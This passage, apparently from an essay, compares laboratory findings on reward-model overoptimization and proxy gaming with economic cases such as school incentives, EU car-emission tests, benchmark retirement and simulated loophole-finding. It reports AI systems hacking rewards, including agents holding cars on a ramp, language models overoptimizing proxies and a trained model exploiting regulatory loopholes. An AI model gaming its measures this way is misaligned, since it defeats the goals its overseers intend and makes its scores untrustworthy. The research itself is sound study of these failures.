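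Outside language models, the decline in true reward can be sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. True reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks learned to hold the cars they controlled on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because some passengers never got onto the highway.

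A smooth curve fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted the failures in the larger ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends isn't enough to catch every such failure. Most of their proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, but that didn't prevent the failures.

The results also depended on how pressure was measured. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed roughly constant. A graph of the true reward against the proxy would show the traffic result as a vertical drop.

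Many imperfect proxies can be heavily optimized without making true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested proxies in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees. They drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended in more and more of the other to make proxies increasingly far from it. They measured optimization pressure by how little randomness they left in the agent's choices. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. That percentage depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

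Their explanation is geometric. Each possible way of behaving is a point in a many-sided solid, and the point's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction, and optimizing means moving as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving along it increases the true reward until the agent reaches a face of the solid. After that, the agent can only move along the face, which may reduce the true reward.

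A school can serve as a two-dimensional example, with invented numbers. Suppose education is the sum of tested and untested skills, and the proxy gives tested skills three times as much weight. The school starts with spare hours and moves in the proxy's direction, adding three units of tested skill for every unit of untested skill. The hours run out at six units of tested skill and two of untested skill, when education is 8. After that, the school can raise the proxy only by giving up untested skill to make room for tested skill. How this changes education depends on how many hours a unit of each skill takes.

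| Hours per unit of tested skill, relative to untested | Education when the hours run out | Education at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 8 | 7 |
| The same | 8 | 8 |
| Half as many | 8 | 10 |

The proxy is equally wrong in all three rows. Predicting a decline requires knowing what the school gives up when it pursues higher scores, which the proxy's error doesn't show.

### How much better measurement can help

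Aouad and colleagues come closest to a law that covers both pressure and data. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and had the gold model judge the answers in pairs. They trained proxies on these judgements, applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

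For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99 percent of the variation in this peak. The square root of M explained 80 percent, and M itself 57 percent. The pattern also held when best-of-n was replaced with a gentler method that reweights answers by their proxy scores, and when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. With noise, the square root of log M explained about 95 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and log M explained marginally more.

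The theory behind the pattern gives a ceiling on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL budget, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. When p is high, comparisons made for one prompt help with others. Part of the ceiling depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. An optimizer can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the maximum of a set of normal draws grows very slowly with the size of the set.

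With p = 1, the ceiling is as follows, in multiples of σ:

| Comparisons | K = 5 nats | K = 10 nats | K unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 30,000 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and doesn't raise it at all if the KL budget is small. Data matters more when prompts overlap less. At p = 0.01, the same increase raises the ceiling for an unlimited KL budget by a factor of 1.8, though from a lower starting point. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL budget K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the ceiling.

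The proof assumes that the true qualities of the answers are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that someone chose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers would turn out to be good or relevant. M is one of the few laboratory quantities that anyone could count in an economy, for example as the number of school inspections. If the proof's assumptions held for those inspections, a ministry that carried out a thousand times as many might expect only a modest improvement in what its rankings can achieve.

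Normality seems to matter least. The square-root pattern appeared even though the gold scores were skewed for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. Independence is more restrictive, because it means that you learn nothing about similar answers by evaluating one. Inspectors who learn why one school is failing can usually recognize the same problem elsewhere. They also use what they have found to choose where to look next, which the proof rules out. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive data collection to future work, along with tests on human preferences.

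The ceiling also concerns only the best achievable result. It gives no value for b, so it doesn't show how quickly results get worse after the peak.

### The missing horizontal axis

Nobody measures an economy in nats, and the obvious substitutes are the money at stake, the number of firms, the computing power in use and the time elapsed.

KL records how far behavior has moved, while money, which is closest to what people usually mean by pressure, is only a reason to move. The same bonus may transform one workplace and barely affect another, because people differ in how easily they can raise the measure and in what they would have to give up. An economist who used bonus size as the horizontal axis would have to work out the response separately for each workplace.

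The number of firms could be treated as n in best-of-n and converted to KL only if a single buyer chose the top-scoring firm and no firm had learned from any other. In most markets, firms copy one another, and many survive without being the best at anything.

Computing power does not work as a measure of pressure even in the laboratory. Gao and colleagues found that a language model five times larger peaked at almost the same KL, whereas in Pan and colleagues' traffic task the larger networks went wrong and the smaller ones did not. The amount of KL that the same computation produces also depends on the optimization method. Doubling the number of draws in best-of-n adds less than 0.7 nats, while doubling the number of reinforcement learning steps roughly quadruples the total KL.

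Time in an economy is analogous to training steps, and KL rises with training steps while the algorithm and its settings stay the same. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, however, models with loose limits on KL did best after a quarter of the training data and then declined, so the time of the peak depended on the limit. An economy's technology, laws and population also change over time, and these changes can affect the target whether or not anyone is pursuing the proxy.

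One could try to calculate the KL divergence of an economy by listing what people do and comparing the share of each activity before and after a policy. Suppose 10 percent of lessons were test drills before a bonus and 40 percent were afterwards. Classifying each lesson as either a drill or not gives a divergence of 0.31 nats. Now suppose a more detailed record of the same lessons shows that drills on past exam papers rose from 1 to 36 percent of the total, while other drills fell from 9 to 4 percent. The divergence for the same school over the same years is then 1.01 nats.

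In the laboratory, the KL divergence is finite because the units of text are the same before and after training, and the starting model gives every possible answer some probability. But an economy can produce entirely new things. If a bank invents a new kind of loan, that loan's old share is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization, since the optimizer directly raises it. Economies also have records of their proxies, so plotting the target against the proxy is a reasonable way to look for a rise and fall. But this plot doesn't let us use the fitted formulas, because they are written in terms of d, and the researchers found no satisfactory formula connecting d with the proxy score.

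### Coefficients fitted under weaker incentives

Suppose an economist settled on the size of the bonus anyway, fitted a and b to ten years of data from schools with small bonuses, and used them to predict the effect of a large one. The macroeconomist Robert Lucas published the standard objection, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Relationships in economic data reflect the choices people made under the policies of the time. A new policy gives people reasons to choose differently, which changes the relationships the forecast relies on.

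In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) quote the economist Fernández-Villaverde, who writes that without a structural model, "any variation in policy renders previous observations useless." A structural model specifies what people want, what they can do and what they know, so that one can work out how they would respond to a policy they haven't experienced. A training algorithm follows the same procedure when the stakes rise, which is part of the reason constant coefficients could describe a whole laboratory run. But teachers may do things for a large bonus that they would never have considered for a small one.

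Hennessy and Goodhart (the Goodhart of Goodhart's law) supply a small structural model of their own. Put in terms of a lender, it works as follows. The lender has honest records of past borrowers and uses them to predict repayment from a figure such as savings. Each unit of savings adds β points to a borrower's score. The lender then publishes the formula. New borrowers can exaggerate their savings by an amount m at a cost of (c/2)m², and they choose m to maximize their score minus this cost. The best choice is

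m = β/c,

which inflates every score by β²/c.

If β is 2 and c is 4, borrowers exaggerate by half a unit and scores are one point too high. If c is 1 instead, they exaggerate by two units and scores are four points too high. The honest records are the same in both cases because the earlier borrowers had no reason to exaggerate, so the lender couldn't learn anything about c by collecting more of them.

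The form of the cost matters as well as its size. Under the quadratic cost, doubling β quadruples the inflation. If the cost rises extremely steeply with exaggeration, doubling β only doubles the inflation. Anyone extrapolating from a curve fitted at low pressure would have to assume one of these patterns, and couldn't test that assumption with the low-pressure data.

A lender who knows the cost of exaggerating can correct for it. Under the quadratic cost above, everyone exaggerates by the same amount, so subtracting β²/c from each score restores the original predictions. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate, those with larger savings add more, and the lender has to lower the points per unit instead. With β = 2 and c = 4, the lender would lower them from 2 to about 1.46. Borrowers would then report about 1.37 times their true savings, which brings the score back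 to about 2 points per unit of true savings.

A forecaster with the right structural model can predict behavior under incentives that nobody has tried, so extrapolation looks more feasible than the Lucas critique alone would suggest. But Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the lender knows the costs of manipulation. A forecaster would have to learn those costs by studying borrowers, because experiments on language models don't measure them.

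The model also doesn't produce the downturn seen in the laboratory. Exaggerating savings doesn't affect whether a borrower repays, so the gap between the proxy and the target widens while the target stays the same. The harm is the effort borrowers waste on exaggerating, which continues even when the lender corrects for it perfectly. A lender who ignores that effort will put more weight on the data than is best for society.

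### The extrapolator's circle

Learning the costs of manipulation requires studying the people the forecast is about, and enough study of them makes the forecast unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in 2008. Khosrowi (2019) explains it in *Extrapolation of causal effects* with a simple example. Suppose an experiment in one population shows that X causes Y by way of Z. To justify extending that result to another population, a researcher might check that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But a researcher who has established both already knows that X causes Y in the new population, so the experiment has added nothing.

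Some differences between populations are easier to adjust for than others. If smaller classes help more where teachers are better, a researcher who knows the quality of teachers in both places can adjust for it. But this assumes that teacher quality works the same way in both places, which is harder to check. Khosrowi describes supplementary lessons that make schooling more effective in one population by helping students review the material, but less effective in another, where classmates stigmatize those who attend. Adjusting for the number of lessons would then push the forecast in the wrong direction.

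A forecaster has much the same problem with the coefficient b. In the best-of-n formula with a = 1, the gain at d = 0.5 is 0.45 if b = 0.2 and 0.475 if b = 0.1, a difference that most school systems would struggle to detect. Yet the gain peaks at d = 2.5 in the first case and d = 5 in the second. To tell the two apart with noisy data, someone would have to push the schools much of the way to the nearer peak, and would then be learning the answer by experimenting on the schools.

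Steel proposed a solution called comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the experimental population, then compares the two populations only at the late stages through which any effect must pass. His example is aflatoxin B1, a mold toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the same disease, so their records alone couldn't show whether the toxin was responsible. Comparing late stages of the process in animals and people offered another way to find out.

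*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls this the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolation may be possible without it. Khosrowi thinks it helps mainly when both the cause and its suspected effect have already occurred in the new population, as they had with aflatoxin. A government considering a bonus it has never paid has no process to trace yet. He argues that the statistics economists prefer can't show whether the populations are similar enough, so economists may need qualitative evidence. For schools, that could include asking teachers what they would drop if the bonus doubled.

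This circularity is less of a problem for weaker claims. To expect some proxy gap, a forecaster has to know that the measure is imperfect and that people gain by raising it, and can check both before any harm appears. To expect a decline, the forecaster also has to know what people will sacrifice for the measure and how much it matters to the target, which is harder but still possible with partial knowledge. Forecasting where the peak falls requires much more knowledge, because small errors about the early years become large errors about the peak.

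### The experimenters' own warning

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott argues that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. Gao and colleagues were cautious about extrapolating their own results. They reported visually similar curves in a second environment, where models answer questions with the help of web pages, but listed confirmation in other settings as future work. They also warned that results from an artificial judge might not transfer to real ones, for instance because reward models have a lot in common.

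"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises caution about extrapolation because later systems may be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warns that the scaling laws may then break down, possibly with abrupt changes that interrupt the smooth trends. In 2022 this was a warning about future language models, but people can already manipulate a measure deliberately, as when teachers alter marks or borrowers exaggerate their savings.

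## What changes when the metric is revised?

The laboratory curve describes optimization against a single fixed proxy. Governments and companies rarely keep a measure fixed for long. When teachers find ways to raise exam scores without teaching more, the exam board changes the exam, and a curve fitted to the old exam no longer applies.

Revising the metric can postpone the downturn, in theory for a long time. How much a revision helps depends on how soon it happens and how much of the old behavior persists afterward. This assumes that optimization hasn't also corrupted the judges who supply the new measure.

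### Joining several rounds together

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to a proxy that developers retrain along the way. Suppose they split the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model on new comparisons before each one. A single round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

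The slope is zero where a − b log d + b log k − b = 0, so the peak comes at

d = k × e^(a/b − 1), where R = b × d.

Both the distance to the peak and its height are k times their values for a single round. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Rounds | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | R at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 118 | 5.4 |

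The four-round curve has the same shape as the one-round curve but is four times as wide and four times as tall. It still turns down eventually, but developers can apply far more pressure before it does.

The formula assumes that the coefficients a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up from one round to the next. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL appeared to grow in their runs, and left experiments with several rounds to future work.

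They also expected the formula to fail above some number of rounds. Aouad and colleagues proved that if gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of one, no policy can gain more than √2 × d. In the example above, the formula gives a gain above that ceiling when a distance of 2.7 is split into more than six rounds, so it must fail there.

Even in theory, retraining leaves *a* unchanged, and Gao and colleagues associate *a* with the losses from random noise. Similarly, a new exam with as much marking error as the old one rewards luck just as much.

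The table also assumes that each revision arrives just as the old proxy reaches its peak. If each round runs on to d = 8, it ends with a loss of 0.3, and four rounds lose 1.3 in total. An exam board that revises its papers every five years may keep up if teachers discover the weaknesses slowly, but not if a tutoring industry finds them in six months.

### Four rounds in the laboratory

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining of the reward model. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 million or 160 million, and a language model with 410 million. In each of four rounds, they trained a new reward model on the gold model's choices between the current language model's answers to 1,000 prompts, then optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random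 seeds and one with four.

The experiments varied what carried over between rounds. The reward model learned from either all past comparisons or only some of them, and the language model either restarted from its original state or continued from where the last round had left it.

Restarting the language model each round and keeping all past comparisons gave the best results. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the restarted models kept positive scores even at high KL. But the improvement flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four, whatever settings the researchers chose. The full distributions of proxy and gold scores also diverged again at high KL in every round, so the average gap did not capture all of the remaining error.

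Models that continued from an overoptimized state often failed to recover. In one setting, the language model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long optimization, which had left little variety in the model's answers. Starting each round from a point between an earlier starting model and the latest one produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

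These results don't follow the formula. The formula describes a continued model, whose distances add up across rounds, but the continued model did worst in the experiment. The restarted model went back to a distance of zero each round, so its improvement must have come from better reward models, which means the coefficients changed. The formula might have fit the results better if the researchers had stopped each round at its peak, but they gave every round the same number of steps, so the early rounds went well past their peaks.

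None of these experiments involved an economy, but an economy probably resembles the continued model more than the restarted one. When a ministry replaces an exam, teachers keep the habits they learned under the old one, and tutoring companies keep their staff and customers. Nobody can return the schools to how they were before testing began. The best laboratory results depended on that kind of reset, so they probably overstate how much revising a metric can help an economy.

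An economy usually keeps more variety than an overoptimized model because, for example, some schools never cared much about the exam and new ones open. A ministry can also copy the part of the successful procedure that doesn't need a reset, which is keeping the old evidence. That evidence could help it avoid replacing an exam that rewarded memorized essays with one that rewards memorized formulas.

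### When repeated revision settles

Each revision changes how people behave, and their behavior supplies the evidence for the next revision. Suppose a university sets its admission cut-off each year at the average score of the previous year's applicants. Applicants respond to a higher cut-off by cramming, so that their average score is 10 plus e times the cut-off they face. Then

next year's cut-off = 10 + e × this year's cut-off.

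Starting from 0 with e = 0.5, the cut-off goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and levels off at 20. With e = 1.2, it goes to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keeps rising. The cut-off levels off only if applicants respond to a one-point increase with less than one point of extra cramming.

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a general framework for this kind of feedback in 2020, under the name performative prediction. They call a model performatively stable if people's response to it produces data that give the same model back when someone retrains it. The cut-off of 20 is stable in this sense. As Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, summarize the early results, retraining converges to a unique stable model if

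εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The loss measures prediction error. β limits how sharply the loss's slope can change, and γ is its minimum curvature. For the university, which uses squared errors, β equals γ, so the condition is e < 1.

Many systems don't meet the condition. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in a reward model can greatly change which answers are best, so their procedure isn't guaranteed to settle. Thresholds cause the same problem. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and among public school students in Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

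Suppose, in an extreme version of this case, that students graduate if they get help and fail if they don't, and that the school helps those whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half. A model that predicts failure for everyone triggers help for everyone, so they all graduate. The school retrains the model on that year's data, the new model predicts success for everyone, the help stops, and everyone fails. The predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1 with each retraining.

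Farina and Perdomo show that choosing at random among the successive models produced by a suitable learning method can give stability without restricting how people respond. One such method is to retrain on all past years instead of only the latest. In the school example, the predictions then go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and close in on one half. Half the classes graduate, so no other fixed prediction would have fitted the record better. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping all the data, though their benefit may simply have come from having more of it.

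But revising a metric until it is stable can still produce an accurate forecast of a bad result. In the school example, half the classes fail, even though everyone would have got help and graduated if the model had predicted failure every year. Farina and Perdomo distinguish stable models from optimal ones, which have the lowest error once people's responses are taken into account. A model can have one property without the other, and neither guarantees that people want the outcome it predicts.

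### Patching simulated rules

Legislators often revise a rule by closing the loopholes people have found in it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated this process with SocioHack, a set of 72 artificial rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, with later amendments removed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 contain the same loopholes but are set in invented worlds.

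A language model reads the rules and proposes a strategy, a second language model simulates the outcome, and the first earns a reward for doing well. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes. After each round of training, the system adds a new rule for every successful loophole.

In the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61 percent of the loopholes that real institutions later closed. Best-of-n, with the same number of attempts and no training, found 54 percent. The cases came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so many of them may have been in the model's pretraining data. Training raised the figure from 44 to 52 percent in the systems with planted loopholes, but in the invented worlds best-of-n found 61 percent and the trained model 52. Most of the discoveries therefore don't seem to depend on sustained optimization.

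The researchers then ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the model kept finding loopholes. Many of the patches addressed how the reward was written but left the weakness in place, so later strategies were often reworded versions of earlier ones that complied with the latest rule. Making the penalties in the scoring up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found.

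Liu and colleagues conclude that patching doesn't converge. The outcome looks slightly better when judged by the scores, because most systems reached their highest scores early and later loopholes tended to yield less. A tax authority would care more about the revenue it lost than about the number of loopholes people knew. Still, the scores measure what the person using a loophole gains, which may be quite different from what everyone else loses.

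The simulator stayed frozen, so only the language model learned. Real courts can rule against a strategy that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and tax inspectors get better at recognizing old tricks in new wording. Real legislatures are also much slower than this simulation, which added patches after every round. The simulation could make patching look either worse or better than it is. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

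The method could also be used to look for a rule's weaknesses before the rule takes effect. Experts would have to check the findings, and at the success rate reported here, the method would miss about two in five of the loopholes that people eventually find.

### Official and on-road emissions

The European Union's rules on car emissions provide a record of a real metric being revised. Since 2009, they have limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits apply to emissions in a standard laboratory test, but the goal is to lower emissions on the road. The proxy gap is the percentage by which on-road emissions exceed the official figure.

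In 2017 the EU began replacing its old test with one meant to represent real driving better. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) had expected this to cut the gap roughly in half. One of them, Peter Mock, warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that the new test had its own loopholes and that the gap could grow again.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compiles the record since then. It mainly uses readings from about 8 million cars, taken by the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. It also uses fuel consumption that drivers logged on a German website, which was the source for ICCT's 2024 study of the same title, covering about 162,600 cars. The figures below exclude plug-in hybrids.

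| Year of registration | Official test | Gap | On-road data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | Earlier ICCT studies |
| 2016 | Old | 37% | Earlier ICCT studies |
| 2018 | New | 8% | Drivers' logs |
| 2022 | New | 14% | Drivers' logs |
| 2021 | New | 18% | Fuel meters |
| 2022 | New | 18% | Fuel meters |
| 2023 | New | 19% | Fuel meters |

The rows come from different samples, so they don't form one series. In the newest edition of the drivers' logs, for example, the gap for 2021 to 2023 is only 11 to 12 percent. But each source can show its own trend. Under the old test, the gap widened by an average of 2.2 percentage points a year. Under the new test, it widened by 1.5 points a year in the earlier logs and by half a point a year in the meter data.

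The revision removed most of the gap at once, more than ICCT had expected. The gap then began to grow again, apparently more slowly. This is what one would expect if carmakers carried their experience from one test to the next. The economy's version of the laboratory curve may therefore be a sawtooth, in which the gap widens, drops at each revision and widens again.

The evidence for renewed growth isn't conclusive. In Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, a spokesperson for the European carmakers' association said that the meters hadn't been running long enough to establish a trend, and that fuel use depends on traffic, terrain, weather and driving style. Those conditions explain why fuel use differs between drivers, but they could explain a widening gap only if they had become steadily worse for fuel economy. The European Commission's first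 meter data came from 600,000 cars and, according to Auto Express, showed gaps of 24 percent for petrol cars and 18 percent for diesel. In Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*, the Commission said the data weren't yet "broad or representative enough" for firm conclusions.

The new test brought official emissions figures closer to on-road emissions, but no car burned less fuel because of it. A smaller gap between the two therefore doesn't mean that cars became cleaner. Checking whether they did requires comparing changes in official and on-road emissions over the same years.

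| New cars, 2018 to 2023 | Official emissions | Estimated on-road emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | −28% | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Among cars with engines, nearly all of the improvement appeared only in official figures. Sales of electric cars produced the rest, which was real. The pattern was similar under the old test. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment, puts the fall in emissions since 2000 at 31 percent in official figures and 10 percent on the road. In both periods the gap between proxy and target widened while the target improved, so this record supports the mechanism but shows no downturn in the target.

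The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery that drivers can charge and a fuel engine. The official figure assumes that a certain share of distance is driven on electricity, but drivers use the engine far more than it assumes. Díaz and colleagues found that on-road emissions exceeded the official figure by 265 percent for cars registered in 2021, 323 percent for 2022 and 401 percent for 2023. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports newer data from 220,000 cars, in which plug-in hybrids emitted 145 grams per kilometer on the road, compared with 169 for conventional cars.

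On these figures, replacing a conventional car with a plug-in hybrid lowers actual emissions by 24 grams per kilometer and official emissions by well over 100. A manufacturer can therefore meet its legal limit with plug-in hybrids while selling fewer fully electric cars, which would have cut emissions far more. Actual emissions may still fall, but by less than they would have with an accurate formula.

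The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and has scheduled another correction for 2027. Any corrections after that will depend on politics. newmobility.news (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. The law also requires the Commission to consider a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's figures from 2030 if the gap keeps growing. If the adjustment fully offset the growth, a manufacturer would gain nothing by doing better only in the laboratory.

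### Faulty tests and worn-out tests

A metric can need replacing even if nobody has gamed it. AI developers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automated tests that check each solution, to compare their models' coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure.

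The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6 percent of the set) and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that reject correct solutions.

Prior exposure raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The flawed tests found in the audit make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If they accepted only the solution their writers had in mind, a model that always wrote correct code in its own way would score about 84 percent, and a model that had memorized the expected solutions could score higher.

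Optimization can expose a flaw in a metric without having caused it. This kind of fault was there from the beginning, but it hardly mattered while models were weak. A model that solves 30 percent of the problems fails mostly because it can't write the code. Once models solve 80 percent, errors in the benchmark may cause a large share of the remaining failures, and developers who keep raising the score are increasingly training models to fit those errors.

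In July 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding problems. Withdrawing a benchmark doesn't by itself imply that anyone cheated, since the tests may be faulty. People can fix faulty tests by checking them more carefully, but a benchmark whose answers have leaked into training data needs new problems, and those will leak too if developers publish them.

### Secrecy, randomization and multiple metrics

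Institutions can also design metrics that need revising less often. The most familiar method is to keep exam questions secret, which works well against memorization but less well against an optimizer that gets many attempts and sees its score each time. SocioHack let a language model read the regulations and the scoring criteria, but hid the list of possible actions and how those actions led to outcomes. The model found loopholes anyway, because it could learn from the rewards which strategies scored well.

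A lender that hides its formula but accepts or rejects thousands of applications a day still reveals a good deal about it, while an annual exam reveals much less. Secrecy also harms honest people. A borrower can't contest a decision without knowing how the lender made it, and a school can't improve its teaching if nobody says what good teaching involves. Publishing the syllabus while hiding the questions is a reasonable compromise, provided the questions cover the syllabus.

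Randomization makes a broad measure affordable. Suppose inspectors could test a school in any of ten subjects, but pick two at random after the year's teaching has finished. Over many years, all ten subjects count equally, as if inspectors had tested them all, but testing costs a fifth as much. The school can't know in advance which eight subjects will go untested, so it has no reason to neglect them. It can still neglect anything that isn't on the list, such as kindness or curiosity. Luck also plays a larger part in each year's result. If the school's scores vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of subjects alone gives its reported average a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Teachers will reasonably object to that when jobs depend on the result.

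Using several metrics at once helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a noisy proxy, where the error had three times the variance of true quality, only a quarter of each extra point was true quality. Averaging several such proxies raises that share, by an amount that depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

| Number of metrics | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
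|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 77% | 38% | 27% |
| 100 | 97% | 40% | 27% |

When errors are strongly correlated, a hundred metrics are hardly better than one. Ten exams written by the same board for the same syllabus in the same format are probably closer to the last column than to the first.

The laboratory results are consistent with this. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models from previous rounds, but with small reward models this did no better than using the newest one alone. Averaging worked much better with larger reward models, as did a stricter rule that gave each answer the lowest score it got from any of them. By the fourth round, both came close to the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the data. The stricter rule is closer to regulation that requires a product to pass every test. It stops a producer from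 offsetting a failure on one measure with an extreme score on another, but it can't catch a fault that none of the measures detects.

The fuel meters in European cars are a useful second metric because their errors are largely unrelated to those of the laboratory test. The test can't measure how often owners charge their plug-in hybrids, but the meter records the fuel that the car burns. So far, manufacturers have had little to gain from a good meter reading, because their legal limits depend on the laboratory figure. If the EU uses the readings to adjust those limits, manufacturers will have a reason to lower the readings, either by building cars that burn less fuel or by exploiting weaknesses in how the meters record it.

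## What changes when many optimizers compete?

In the laboratory, experimenters optimized one language model against one score and decided how far to go. In an economy, firms, political parties and universities compete with rivals, and the best move for each depends on what its rivals do. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer can keep the bonus small because the measure is poor. But a firm that would rather not exaggerate in its advertising may have to if its competitors win customers by exaggerating.

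Competition can worsen overoptimization by removing those who hold back from gaming the measure. It can also limit overoptimization, because rivals have a reason to expose each other's tricks and customers can go elsewhere. Which effect is larger depends less on the number of competitors than on whether they share the same biases and whether improving is cheaper than gaming the measure.

### A profession that competes on a proxy

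Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, simulated people who compete on an imperfect measure of a goal they share. Scientists, for example, want to produce true and relevant research, but their careers depend on publications.

Each of 100 people in the simulation has some talent, a level of effort e, and a way of working, which Braganza represents as an angle θ. Their work produces

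proxy score = e × cos θ

contribution to the goal = e × cos(γ − θ)

where γ is the angle between the proxy and the goal. If γ is zero, the proxy is perfect. At 45 degrees, someone who works purely for the proxy (θ = 0) still contributes 0.71 units to the goal per unit of effort. At 90 degrees that person contributes nothing, and beyond 90 degrees does harm.

People choose their effort by weighing its burden against two rewards. One is the satisfaction, of strength g, that they get from contributing to the goal. The other depends on whether their proxy score is above or below a survival threshold, and they mind falling short more than twice as much as they enjoy exceeding it. Braganza defines competition, c, as the share of people below the threshold, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth are safe. In each round, some of those below it lose their jobs at random. Their replacements copy, with small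 errors, how someone above the threshold works. Ways of working that score well can spread without anyone deciding to cheat, because the people who use them stay and train others.

With γ at 45 degrees and nobody caring about the goal, the average contribution to the goal after 100 rounds was highest at about c = 0.6 and lower when competition was milder or fiercer. The proxy score peaked at about the same level of competition. In the laboratory, quality also rose and then fell, but the proxy score kept rising as quality fell. In the simulation, when competition is fierce, many people decide they have no chance, so they stop trying and produce less of everything. The peak remained when Braganza switched off the job losses. It disappeared in a version with a different selection rule, in which satisfaction rose linearly with the proxy score, so the peak comes from discouragement rather than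 the imperfect proxy.

Overoptimization does appear when γ is 90 degrees. The proxy score still peaks near c = 0.6, but the contribution to the goal peaks at a much lower level of competition. Between those two levels, more competition raises the proxy score but reduces the contribution to the goal.

Over 10,000 rounds, if people don't care about the goal, selection favors those who work only for the proxy. Smaldino and McElreath had found the same drift in an earlier model of scientific methods, which didn't include people's own aims. When Braganza made people care about the goal, by setting g to 1, the drift stopped partway over the same number of rounds. His explanation is that people whose work does little good know it, and so can't motivate themselves to work hard enough to compete.

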